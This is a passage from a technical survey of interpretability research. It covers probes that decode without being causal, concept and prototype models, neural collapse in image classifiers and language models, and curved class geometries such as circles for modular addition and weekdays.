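The direction that a probe learns is also a poor guide to what the network uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that decodes truthfulness from the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke its direction down into the features of a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, then by how strongly they affected the model's true-or-false answer. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common. Over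 five runs, ablating features on both lists flipped 10.5% of the answers, compared with 5.9% for the same number of features found only on the probe's list and 1.0% for random features. The features found only on the probe's list therefore mattered less than the shared ones, but still had a clear effect.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that linear probes decoded many of the task's variables in a network that solves Sudokus and mazes, but ablating the probes' directions had about as much effect as ablating random ones. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text, a probe can succeed at every layer while an intervention has most of its effect at only a few.

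### Named concepts with a way around them

Concept bottleneck models are an older way to reserve places for features. The designer assigns each unit of one layer to a labelled concept, such as "whiskers" or "tail", and the network has to compute its answer from those units alone. The concepts rarely cover everything the task needs, so accuracy drops. Many later designs therefore add a side channel, which carries other information from the image around the concept layer to the output.

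Debot and Marra (2025) point out in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that, in the extreme case, the network ignores the concepts altogether. To measure how much a model relies on its side channel, they run it twice, once normally and once with the side channel's contents replaced by something that doesn't depend on the image. The model's Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images that get the same answer both times. They found that leading designs rely heavily on the side channel when trained only for accuracy.

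A low score doesn't always mean the concepts lack the necessary information. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear output layer can't compute that from the two concepts, so the model needs the side channel even though the concepts determine the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forcing such models to use the concepts alone can make them substantially less accurate.

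An unused concept can even score better than a used one on a common test of concept models. The test measures leakage, the extra information about the label that a predicted concept carries beyond its true value. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs. Three had leakage between 0.05 and 0.11, and the fourth, called ECBM, had 0.0017. ECBM's leakage was this low because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so training did not push the concepts to pick up extra information about the label.

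### Prototypes whose pictures mislead

Prototype-based networks classify an image by comparing it with learned prototypes, and they explain the result by showing a picture of each one. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) found that a picture alone does not always show why the model judged an image similar to the prototype. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) showed that slight noise in a photograph can make a network match a bird's-head prototype to a place that looks nothing like a head.

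More recent work shows that explanations can still look convincing when the prototypes are altered. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes networks trained on handwritten digits, each with a decoder that draws its prototypes. When the prototypes were random vectors kept fixed during training, accuracy was comparable and the pictures were still sharp. The rest of the network had adapted to the arbitrary positions, so a clear picture was no evidence that the prototype's position had meant anything before training.

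In another of their networks, which separated zeros from all other digits with 99.83% accuracy, one prototype looked like a clear "0", but its output weights associated it 66% with "other digits". That percentage reflects only this prototype's weights, while the network combines the distances to all four prototypes. The twelve test images closest to the prototype were zeros, and the network labelled each of them correctly. The prototype's appearance therefore matched the images near it but was misleading about its role in the decision.

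### Checks that separate decodable from used

Five checks can tell a geometry that the network uses from a decorative one, but each leaves something open.

Ablation means removing the code from every input and measuring how much worse the network does. In the final version of the sphere network, setting the code to zero cut the AUC for "country" from almost 1 to 0.53, so the later layers depended on something in those three channels. This doesn't show that they used the distance from the centre, because a code of zero lies on neither shell, and such an unfamiliar value could disrupt them for other reasons. Random controls help show how much of the damage is specific to removing the code. If an ablation does no harm, a second copy of the information may have made up for the loss.

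Replacement inserts a chosen value and tests whether the answer moves in the predicted direction, which is less likely to happen by accident than the answer simply getting worse. A near-zero effect, like the sphere's 0.0188, is strong evidence that the network doesn't use the geometry, provided the network would normally produce the inserted values. A large effect is more ambiguous because, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, common interventions often push representations outside their natural range. This is sometimes harmless, but it sometimes activates pathways that are dormant in normal operation.

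A toy network of the kind in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how an intervention can look like a complete success along a direction that contains no part of the unit the network uses. Suppose that two units, *h*₁ and *h*₃, always equal the input, that *h*₂ is always 0, and that the output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. Without intervention, the output always equals *h*₃, and the network ignores *h*₁. For input 1, the state is (1, 0, 1). Replacing its component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the one from input 5 changes the state to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5, which is the correct output for input 5 even though *h*₃ has not changed.

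A place reserved before training is less exposed to this, but that advantage shrinks when training rewards the network for output that responds to the code, as in the later version of the sphere. Good results on replacement then partly confirm that the network learned what it was trained to do.

A swap exchanges the codes of two real inputs, so the network computed each code itself. The combination can still be unnatural, because a code from a text with a country is combined with 61 channels from a text without one. In the final sphere network, swapping moved the "country" logit by 4.4 in the expected direction. The entrant's tests did not compare this shift with the difference between the two texts' ordinary scores, so it is unclear how large the effect is.

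Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why the comparison matters. Copying a whole layer from one input to another reproduces the full difference in output, and for small changes the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to change the answer had three times the effect of copying the whole state just before the output, so the rest of that state must have pushed the answer the other way by about twice the full difference. An effect above 100% therefore doesn't show that a method has isolated a feature especially well. The useful figure for a reserved code is its share of the whole-layer effect.

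Researchers also need to measure what else an edit changes, because an edit that moves every answer is not an edit to one feature. Replacing the code in the final sphere network moved the "country" logit 73 times as far as it moved the other seven on average. But an average can hide damage to one of the seven, and this measure covers only the network's outputs. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated 16 shared features, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The ablation pushed the model towards "False" rather than making it more honest, which counting the changed answers without their direction would have missed.

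The last check is a probe on the remaining channels. It can reveal a second copy of the feature, as the score of 0.9998 did for the sphere, but only an intervention can show which copy the network uses. A failed probe does not prove that the feature is absent. In BlueDot's original classifier, a linear probe for "country" scored 0.487, no better than guessing, but a small non-linear probe on the same layer scored 0.987, so the feature was there in a form that no flat boundary could separate. Too few examples can also make a probe fail. When Su and Zhang examined a benchmark of drone videos, they calculated that their test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so the 0.08 they observed could not show that the information was absent. Anyone who reports that the other channels do not contain the feature should therefore say which kinds of probe they tried and how weak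 a signal those probes could have detected.

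## What remains inside a collapsed class

In the sphere experiment, the network took its answer from channels that the designer had left free. A classifier with collapsed classes has less obvious room for extra information, but the remaining differences between representations of the same class may hold some. How much they can hold depends on whether the collapse is exact.

### Exact collapse and near collapse

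In *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, Tirer and Bruna (2022) count a class as collapsed when a layer of the network maps all the class's training images to a single point. The layer's output is then the same for every one of those images, so it no longer distinguishes, for example, a black cat from a white one.

The unconstrained features model predicts exact collapse. Papyan and colleagues treat exact collapse as a limit that within-class variation approaches during training, and real networks stop short of it. In the networks of Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, for example, NC1 ended between 0.0013 and 0.034. The definition of collapse also covers only training images, and *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* concluded that test images do not collapse.

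A small example shows how much a nearly collapsed class can conceal. Suppose the last layer outputs one number. Cats average −0.5 and ships average +0.5, so the class means are 1 apart. The outdoor half of the cats average −0.49 and the indoor half average −0.51, so the subclass means are 0.02 apart. Within each subclass, the number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.004. The ships split in the same way.

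The variance within a class is 0.01² + 0.004² = 0.000116, which is about 0.05% of the variance between the class means, 0.5² = 0.25. NC1 also divides this ratio by the number of classes, which gives about 0.0002, lower than in any of Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's networks. On a plot of both classes, each class looks like a single dot.

Yet a threshold at −0.5 separates outdoor cats from indoor cats almost perfectly. Each subclass average is 0.01, or 2.5 standard deviations, from the threshold, so only about 0.6% of each subclass falls on the wrong side if the values follow a bell curve. The inspector has to look inside one class at a time, because a single threshold for cats and ships together would put all the ships on the same side and be right only about 75% of the time.

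An inspector can't tell from NC1 whether a class contains subclasses to find. NC1 depends on the combined size of the subclass gap and the noise relative to the distance between classes, while the error depends only on the ratio of the gap to the noise. If the gap and the noise both shrink a thousandfold, NC1 falls a millionfold and the error stays at 0.6%. A class with no subclasses and a standard deviation of 0.0108 has the same NC1 as the class in the example.

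Numerical precision eventually sets a limit. After the thousandfold shrinkage, the subclasses are 0.00002 apart. Near 0.5, 16-bit half-precision numbers are more than 0.0002 apart, so storing the representations in that format would round every cat to exactly −0.5 and erase the setting. A 32-bit format would preserve it.

### Ten classes recovered from five labels

*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) was the first paper to show clearly that real networks behave like this example. Earlier work had found separate clusters for subclasses within a class, but it did not test for collapse, and its networks were much more accurate on some subclasses than on others.

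Researchers merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs by index number, so airplanes shared a label with dogs, and cats shared one with ships. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels for 350 epochs, continuing well after it stopped making mistakes on the training images. NC1 and NC2, computed for the five merged classes, fell as they do in ordinary neural collapse.

To look for the original classes, they took the training representations of one merged class at a time and reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours close. They then used an automatic clustering method to split each merged class into two groups, giving ten groups, and trained a linear classifier on the full representations to predict which group each example belonged to. On the original ten-class test set, the classifier was more than 93% accurate, about as accurate as an ordinary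 ResNet-18 or a linear classifier trained with the true labels.

The method used some outside knowledge, because the researchers told it that each merged class had two parts. The groups have no names, so the researchers tried every way of matching groups to classes and reported the best. Picking the best matching can't explain the result, since with random groups even the best would be right only about half the time. The result also can't be an illusion of the t-SNE maps, which can suggest clusters where there are none, because the final test used new images and their true labels.

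The group also measured the average squared distance between images of each pair of original classes. By the end of training, cats and ships were closer to each other than to classes with different labels, but cats were closer still to other cats. The ten original classes formed clusters early in training, and training on the merged labels later drew them together in pairs. The subclasses were still visible after 1,000 epochs, so the separation wasn't just a result of stopping too early.

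It is less clear how close the collapse came to being exact. With five classes, the plotted form of NC1 covers only four of the 512 directions in a ResNet-18's last layer, and the difference between cats and ships could lie in the other 508. The distance measurements cover every direction, but the paper presents them as shades on a heatmap rather than as ratios. The result therefore shows that a network can pass the usual test for collapse and still separate subclasses almost perfectly, though the separation may have been larger than in the one-number example.

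### When the subclasses disappear

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found the effect in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG networks. Its strength varied across the nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay they tried. Papyan and colleagues had found neural collapse in all three families, so an inspector can't tell from the usual collapse measures whether a network has the effect.

How distinct the subclasses remain also depends on how much they resemble each other. CIFAR-100 comes with 20 official groups of five related classes. In a ResNet-18 trained with those groups as labels, bicycles and motorcycles mixed with each other but stayed apart from the buses, pickup trucks and trains in their group. Crabs and lobsters also mixed, while the three other invertebrates in their group stayed more distinct. The subclasses separated much better when the 100 classes were merged into 20 groups at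 random instead.

This seriously limits what an inspector can expect, because the classes in real datasets are usually natural ones. The merged-label experiment shows that a network can keep two things as different as cats and ships apart under one label. An inspector more often wants to distinguish tabby cats from Siamese cats, and the vehicle result suggests that such differences are the most likely to fade. But the evidence consists of t-SNE maps, which don't establish that the network erased the difference between bicycles and motorcycles, because a probe may still separate two subclasses that overlap on a map.

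The opposite experiment shows that labels alone don't determine the arrangement either. The group randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels. The unconstrained features model would place all 20 labels equally far apart. In the real network, the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes at the end of training.

They also proved a theorem for a small network whose inputs come from four clusters, two for each label. After a certain number of training steps, two inputs from the same cluster have much closer hidden representations than two inputs from different clusters with the same label. The proof requires far more input dimensions than examples. With a million dimensions, there must be far fewer than 100 examples. The proof also uses a loss with no minimum, so training never reaches anything like the terminal phase.

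The theorem does include one feature of an imposed geometry, fixed last-layer weights. Whether the experimental result carries over to a large network with a fixed simplex is an open question. The papers that proposed such classifiers did not try to recover merged classes. The closest evidence is the transfer comparison by Koromilas and colleagues. A probe distinguished car models much less well on a fixed-simplex network than on an ordinary one, though the fixed weights may not be the reason.

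Some recent evidence links compression to worse performance on new classes in general. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of network on datasets such as CIFAR-10 and tested their representations on classes absent from training. Networks with almost the same accuracy on the trained classes could differ markedly on the new ones. A low effective dimension predicted poor results on the new classes. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which a class cluster varies in ways that matter for separating it. In the theory behind this measure, a lower dimension makes the trained classes easier to separate, so compression that helps with the trained task may hurt performance on others.

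They found the same pattern in ImageNet networks for which the PyTorch software library distributes two sets of weights. The newer weights were always more accurate on ImageNet, but the older ones did better on new classes when they had higher effective dimension and higher utility, a related measure. These are correlations, and they don't fit every case. Networks trained with the losses that Koromilas and colleagues proposed kept far fewer directions of variation within classes, yet they transferred better than ordinary networks. The number of directions that remain seems to matter less than which differences they encode.

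### Prototype networks and the claim of redundancy

Losing variation within a class would especially harm networks that explain a decision by pointing to parts of an image. A prototype network divides an image into a grid of patches and computes a vector for each. It also learns several prototypes for every class, each meant to represent a typical part, such as a cardinal's crest or wing. To score a prototype, the network compares it with every patch and takes the best match. A final linear layer adds up these scores for each class.

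In the standard design, ProtoPNet, training also moves each prototype onto the nearest patch vector from a training image of its class, so that the network can display that patch. An explanation then reads "this is a cardinal because this part looks like that crest, and this part looks like that wing". The earlier doubts about whether such pictures match what the network computes still apply. A separate problem is that if all ten cardinal prototypes show the crest, the explanation contains only one reason.

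Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, attribute this redundancy to neural collapse. They argue that late in training, all the patch vectors of a class converge towards the class mean. That mean is then the best position for every prototype of the class, so the prototypes all become copies of one vector, an outcome the researchers call a "geometric inevitability".

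Neural collapse is not enough to support the argument. In an ordinary classifier, NC1 describes the last layer, where each image has one vector, usually the average of its patch vectors. That average can be the same for every image in a class even when the patches within each image differ. If every cardinal has a crest patch at (2, 0) and a wing patch at (0, 2), every cardinal's average is (1, 1). The class has collapsed exactly, but two prototypes can still distinguish the crest from the wing. Jia and colleagues derive the link from theory and do not report measuring NC1 for the patches. A simpler explanation is that one part of the bird identifies the species best, and training draws every prototype to it.

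### Adaptive Manifold Prototypes

Their remedy, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes, imposes a geometry on the prototypes themselves. The prototypes of a class must have length one and be at right angles to one another. If they are the columns of a matrix *U*, then *U*ᵀ*U* = *I*. The matrices that satisfy this condition form the Stiefel manifold, and the method moves the prototypes back onto it after every training step. Two prototypes of the same class can therefore never coincide.

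For a class with prototypes *u*_1, …, *u*_K and patch vectors *f*, the score is

*z* = Σ_k σ_k max_f (*u*_k · *f*)²

where the maximum is over the patches of the image. The weights σ_k are learned and can't be negative. Each training step lowers them slightly and sets any that would fall below zero to exactly zero, which removes prototypes that contribute little. Every class starts with ten. After training, most bird images activated three and most car images four.

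Keeping prototypes at right angles to each other doesn't by itself make each one correspond to a part. A patch vector (3, 4) has squared projections of 9 and 16 on the two coordinate axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes these to 24.5 and 0.5. The total is 25 in both cases, so a classifier that depends only on the total gives the same output with either pair of axes. The method therefore adds one penalty for prototypes that respond all over the image and another for prototypes of the same class that respond in the same place.

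Jia and colleagues tested the method on 200 bird species and 196 car models. The table gives results on the birds with a ResNet50. MGProto is the most accurate of the earlier prototype networks in this comparison. Consistency measures whether a prototype matches the same body part in different images, and stability measures whether the match holds after small changes to an image. OIRR compares the relevance an explanation assigns outside the bird with the relevance it assigns inside. DAUC measures how much of the network's confidence remains as the most relevant pixels are removed. Lower values are better for OIRR and DAUC.

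| Network | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability | OIRR | DAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 84.0 | 56.0 | 42.0 | 39.0 | 6.20 |
| MGProto | 86.6 | 71.4 | 45.8 | 30.8 | 4.02 |
| Adaptive Manifold Prototypes, no right-angle constraint | 85.2 | 65.0 | 44.2 | 36.5 | 4.95 |
| Adaptive Manifold Prototypes, complete | 88.4 | 76.8 | 49.2 | 28.1 | 3.45 |

An ordinary ResNet50 without prototypes reached 85.1%, and the best uninterpretable network in the comparison reached 89.2%. On the cars, the complete method reached 92.0%, compared with 90.5% for MGProto. So imposing this geometry didn't reduce accuracy, and removing the constraint made every measure worse.

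These numbers support the method more than the theory behind it. Consistency and stability are measured one prototype at a time, so ten prototypes that all match the beak could get perfect scores on both. The most direct evidence about redundancy is a study in which 50 people rated, among other things, how distinct the highlighted regions were, and preferred the new method to ProtoPNet and another older network. MGProto, which encourages diversity with a penalty rather than a strict constraint, also has higher consistency than the new method does when its constraint is removed. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that redundancy is inevitable without a strict constraint.

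The constraint also can't restore differences between patches that the layer below has erased. If every patch of every cardinal had the same vector, ten prototypes at right angles would give ten different numbers for that one vector, and none would correspond to a crest or a wing. The method can only work if the patch vectors haven't fully collapsed, or if training with the constraint keeps them from collapsing. Measuring the variation among patches with and without the constraint would show which is true.

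Squaring the projection may also weaken the explanations, because a patch that points in exactly the opposite direction to a prototype scores as highly as one that matches it. The method chooses its example picture by the same squared score, so it could in principle present two patches as alike when they point in opposite directions.

### Collapse in language models

A language model is also a classifier in a sense, because it predicts the next token of a text, a word or piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Each possible next token is a class, and the class "mat" contains the representations of all the contexts that come just before "mat".

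Wu and Papyan (*Linguistic Collapse*, 2024) trained hundreds of small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic children's stories. The models had 3.4 to 205 million parameters. The stories contain 29,233 different tokens, but the widest models had only 1,024 numbers in their last layer, enough for a simplex of at most 1,025 classes. Some tokens are far more frequent than others, and training lasted no more than ten epochs, so none of the usual conditions for neural collapse held.

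The classes can't collapse exactly into separate points here, because the same context can have different continuations. More than half of the training sequences start with "Once upon a time", and only three quarters of these continue with a comma. Identical openings get identical representations, so the same vector belongs to both the comma class and another class. Those two classes can each collapse to a single point only if they share it.

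Still, larger and longer-trained models were closer to collapse. Variation within tokens was lower relative to the distances between them, the class means were more evenly spread, and the nearest-mean rule agreed more often with the model's own predictions. These changes accompanied lower loss on new text. Size and training could explain both trends, so Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one small model, varying only the order of the training data, and compared each copy's measures of collapse with its loss.

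Among these copies, variation within tokens accounted for 19% of the differences in loss (R² = 0.19, *p* = 0.0485). Hyperspherical uniformity, which is how evenly the class means spread over a sphere, and agreement with the nearest-mean rule each accounted for 49%. The group tested seven measures, and a standard correction for that many tests requires *p* to be below about 0.007. Uniformity and nearest-mean agreement easily pass, but variation within tokens does not. The experiment supports a link between the arrangement of the class means and generalisation, but gives little support for a link between the shrinking of classes and generalisation. Wu and Papyan acknowledge that the result may not carry over to larger models.

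Another weakness is that their measure of the shrinking depends on the scale of the representation. For each pair of classes, they divide the average variance by the squared distance between the class means, then divide by that squared distance again to emphasise the pairs that are hardest to tell apart. Because of the second division, doubling every number in a representation reduces the measure to a quarter, even though the geometry is the same. They report that class means get longer in wider networks and with more training, so part of the apparent collapse may come only from this increase in scale.

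### Where the variance lies

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, says an earlier version of his work used a measure of this kind, which produced a false trend of two orders of magnitude. He also withdrew his claims to have found a simplex, because centring alone had produced the average cosine he relied on. The July 2026 version uses proportions of total variance, which don't change when all the numbers double.

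He ran Wikipedia text through 14 existing models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. He grouped the representations in the next-to-last layer by the token that came next, then used a clustering method to sort the tokens into ten broad categories. The total variance splits exactly into the variation among contexts with the same next token, the differences between tokens in a category, and the differences between categories.

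For example, suppose two category means lie at −1 and +1, the token means in each category lie 1 above or below the category's mean, and each token's values vary across contexts with a standard deviation of 4. The variances are 16 for contexts, 1 for tokens and 1 for categories, so context accounts for 16/18, or about 89%, of the total variance.

| Model | Context within a token | Tokens within a category | Between categories |
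|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In every model except GPT-2 XL, whose category means lie almost along one line, context within a token accounts for 79% to 91% of the variance and broad categories for 4% to 12%. Using about 25,000 tokens instead of about 500 barely changed these figures. There was no consistent trend with model size, unlike in Wu and Papyan's models. The difference could come from the measure or from the models, since Wu and Papyan's were much smaller and trained on simpler text.

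### Stored information or unfinished collapse

Abrahao argues that the variation within classes is information the model needs to choose words by context, and that more training would not complete the collapse. The evidence supports the claim about training well, but does not yet show that most of the variation is information the model uses.

The best evidence against unfinished collapse comes from published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In Pythia models, the share of variance between categories rose to between 15% and 21% within the first thousand steps, then fell to around 6%. Meanwhile, the share from context within a token fell to about 67%, then rose above 83%. The models kept getting better at predicting text throughout. If training were slowly completing a collapse, the variation within tokens should have kept shrinking. In four of six Pythia sizes,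 the category share later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. OLMo-2, a model from another family, followed a similar course and met three of the four criteria that Abrahao had fixed in advance.

He also proved that certain categories can't collapse exactly. Take a category that contains only "he" and "she". The model's preference between them depends on *u* · *h*, where *h* is the representation and *u* is the difference between the weight vectors of the two words. If the right choice depends on the context, *u* · *h* must change with the context, so *h* can't be a single point. Let *D* be the average squared distance of the representations from their mean, *q* the average probability of "he", *I* the information that the context gives about the choice, and *R* an upper limit on the length of *u*. Then

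*D* ≥ 16*q*(1 − *q*)*I* / *R*²

If the words are equally common and the context almost settles the choice, *I* is close to 0.69, and *D* must be at least about 2.8/*R*². The minimum is about 0.7 when *R* = 2, but only about 0.0003 when *R* = 100. So despite the paper's title, the theorem rules out exact collapse but allows near collapse. Large weights can make a tiny difference decisive, just as a well-placed threshold could separate the cats by setting. But if a designer forces the contexts for "he" and "she" onto one point in the last layer, the language model can't use context to choose between them.

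The theorem covers only categories of two words, and Abrahao leaves the general case as a conjecture. It also concerns variation within a category, not within a token. If every context before "he" mapped to one point and every context before "she" mapped to another, the category would vary enough to satisfy the bound, with no variation within either token. The theorem therefore can't explain the share of 79% to 91%.

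To find out which variation carries the information, he estimated how much context helps a model choose among the tokens in each category. Categories where context helps more should have more of that variation. The differences between token means fit this prediction in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming categories. When there were more than ten categories, the rank correlations were between 0.58 and 0.85. Estimates from one model also predicted the differences in another, so the correlation is unlikely to reflect only each model's own geometry.

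The variation within tokens, which makes up most of the total, showed no such relation. The component that does track the information accounts for only 4% to 13% of the variance. Abrahao's explanation is that the larger component also stores context for the rest of the prediction, beyond the choice within one category. That may be right, but we would also expect no correlation if the model did not use most of that variation.

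The model must use some of the variation that remains within a class. The word "mat" may follow one context where the model gives it a probability of 90% and another where it gives 10%. Different probabilities require different vectors at the final step, so the contexts of "mat" can't all share a point. But the size of a variation is a poor guide to how much of it the model uses. Context within a token already accounted for 98.8% of the variance in OLMo-2 before any training, whereas the cats' setting could be read almost perfectly from a variation of 0.05%.

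Abrahao ran no intervention, and settling the matter would require one. One test would be to take two contexts with the same next token, swap their deviations from that token's mean at one position in the text, and check whether the probabilities of all the other words move with them. Repeating this for separate groups of directions would show how much of the 79% to 91% affects the model's predictions. Replacing each representation with the mean of its next token would not work, because that mean reveals the token the model is supposed to predict.

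## Equal spacing and the relations between classes

Some classes resemble each other more than others, but a simplex can't show this, since it puts "cat" as far from "dog" as from "truck". One arrangement that does show it has the prototypes cat (*a*, *b*, 0), dog (*a*, −*b*, 0), truck (−*a*, 0, *b*) and ship (−*a*, 0, −*b*), with *a*² + *b*² = 1. The first coordinate separates animals from vehicles. The cosine is *a*² − *b*² between cat and dog and between truck and ship, and −*a*² between any animal and any vehicle. The table gives the cosines for *a*² = 0.8 and for *a*² = 1/3, where the arrangement becomes a simplex.

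| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0.6 → −0.33 | −0.8 → −0.33 | −0.8 → −0.33 |
| Dog | 0.6 → −0.33 | 1 | −0.8 → −0.33 | −0.8 → −0.33 |
| Truck | −0.8 → −0.33 | −0.8 → −0.33 | 1 | 0.6 → −0.33 |
| Ship | −0.8 → −0.33 | −0.8 → −0.33 | 0.6 → −0.33 | 1 |

An inspector could find the two groups from the first set of numbers without knowing the class names. All 24 ways of assigning the names to the second set produce the same table, so it contains no information about which classes are alike.

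Randomly assigning classes to unevenly spaced vectors, as in Gabdullin's systems, is worse for her, because the cosines then differ in ways that don't reflect how the classes are related. If dog and ship swapped places in the first arrangement, cat would have a cosine of 0.6 with ship and −0.8 with dog.

### Where the resemblance can survive

When a layer's class means form an exact simplex, they are all equally far apart, so the distances between them no longer show which classes resemble each other. That information may survive in an earlier layer or in the differences between inputs of the same class. In the merged-label experiment, the halves of a randomly split class stayed closer to each other than to other classes, which is one sign that it does.

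Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, found that residual variation tends to point towards related classes. They assigned each representation from pretrained image, sound and text models to the class whose mean, scaled to length one, had the largest dot product with it. On ImageNet, this rule correctly classified 85.5% of representations from the image model DINOv3 7B.

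They then split each representation into its class mean and a residual, and applied the same random rotation to all the residuals of a class. This changes only the directions in which each cluster spreads, leaving the class means, the size of each cluster and the distances between images of the same class unchanged. Accuracy rose to 100%. Because the rotation was random, the rotated residuals were almost at right angles to every class mean and no longer moved any image towards a wrong class. The original errors must therefore have come from residuals that moved images towards a wrong class.

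For each class, only a few competing classes matter, and they often have related meanings. In the language model Qwen3-32B, each class contained the contexts that immediately precede a particular word in simple stories. The residuals for "cookie" varied most towards "food" and "delicious", and those for "head" towards "face" and "hand". A context that suits "cookie" may suit "food" almost as well, so the relation between the two words appears as variation within a class.

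The evidence for related meanings comes from a few examples, not a score over all the classes. Some of the effect may come from the class means. If the cat and dog means have a cosine of 0.6, a residual of length one along the cat mean has a component of 0.6 along the dog mean. These models are also far from collapse. In DINOv3, the typical residual was between 0.4 and 4.3 times as long as the class mean. The result therefore shows where class relations can persist, but not how much of them remains in a tightly collapsed classifier.

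After rotating the residuals, Avidan and colleagues also rotated each class as a whole, which destroyed any similarity between the class means. Accuracy hardly changed, even when they enlarged the residuals to make the task harder, so once the residuals point in random directions, accuracy barely depends on which classes lie close together. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the arrangement of the means reflects real resemblance between the classes.

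### A task whose classes form a circle

In some tasks, the network needs the relations between classes to work out the answer. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) studies networks that add two numbers modulo 97, as on a clock with 97 hours, where 60 + 50 gives 13. Each of the 97 possible answers is a class. Neural collapse would put the classes at the corners of a simplex in 96 dimensions, but the trained network spaces them evenly around a circle in just two dimensions.

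The group found the circle with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the directions of greatest variation. Both the weight vectors of the final layer and the vectors that the network learned for the input numbers formed circles. A PCA plot shows two dimensions even if the data occupy more, but the group also reports an effective rank of about 2 for the final weights, which suggests that those weights do vary mostly in two dimensions.

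A circle suits this task because angles add the way the numbers do, and going past a full turn is equivalent to subtracting 97. Neighbouring classes on the circle are only 3.7 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.998, compared with −0.01 in the simplex.

However, neighbours on the circle need not be consecutive numbers. The network can put the number *k* at *m* × *k* steps around the circle for any *m* from 1 to 96, and the group reordered the labels before plotting. With *m* = 5, the neighbours of 0 are 39 and 58. Even a geometry that a network learns for itself therefore needs interpretation, since these distances are meaningful for addition but do not represent differences in size.

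Tan and colleagues attribute the departure from a simplex to the relations between classes, each of which is one step on from another, and to a training penalty on using many dimensions. The simplex separates the classes better, so with weight vectors of length one and a temperature of 1, the circle's cross-entropy loss is higher by about 0.24. The penalty, the sum of the weight matrix's singular values, is 13.9 for the circle and 96.5 for the simplex. The circle therefore has the lower total loss once the penalty's strength exceeds 0.24/82.6, or about 0.003.

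This calculation depends on the type of penalty. Ordinary weight decay produces the penalty used here when the weight matrix is a product of two trained matrices. On a single matrix, weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 97 for both shapes, so neither has an advantage.

The numerical example also doesn't describe a network that has learned the task, because at a temperature of 1 neither shape gives the correct answer a probability above 3%. At a temperature of 0.01, the simplex gives it almost 100% and the circle about 26%. The difference in loss is then about 1.35 and the threshold rises to about 0.016, so the argument still works, but the circle needs a stronger penalty.

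The theory assumes that the weights lie in a plane and compares only a circle with a simplex. It explains why the circle can do better, but not why training leads to two dimensions instead of, for instance, four.

Fixing a simplex classifier for this task would rule out the circle in the last layer, though the network might still form one earlier and then map each point to its corner of the simplex. A useful experiment would test whether such a network learns to add correctly. In ordinary training on this task, networks memorise their training examples long before they can answer new ones, and according to Tan and colleagues, they improve on new ones only after the circle has formed.

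### Curved shapes in language models

Language models develop similar shapes from ordinary text. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, the opening post of a 2026 series, describes circles for the days of the week and the months, and smooth curves for years. It attributes these shapes to patterns in the training text, where January tends to appear in contexts more like those of December and February than those of July.

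If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, days two apart have −0.22, and days three apart have −0.90. A regular simplex would use six dimensions and give every pair of days a cosine of −0.17. The post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* stresses that the interesting finding is the order of the days, because seven related words could all lie close together without being in any order.

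Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested whether such shapes affect a model's output. They ran sentences through the language model Llama 3.1 8B in which mainly one thing varied, such as the day, a temperature or a colour, and PCA of the layer 19 representations showed curved shapes. When they gradually moved a representation from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

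Neighbouring days are a weak test of the curve itself, because the straight line between them almost coincides with it. The midpoint of the line from Wednesday to Thursday is 90% of the circle's radius from the centre, while the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is at 22% and far from every day.

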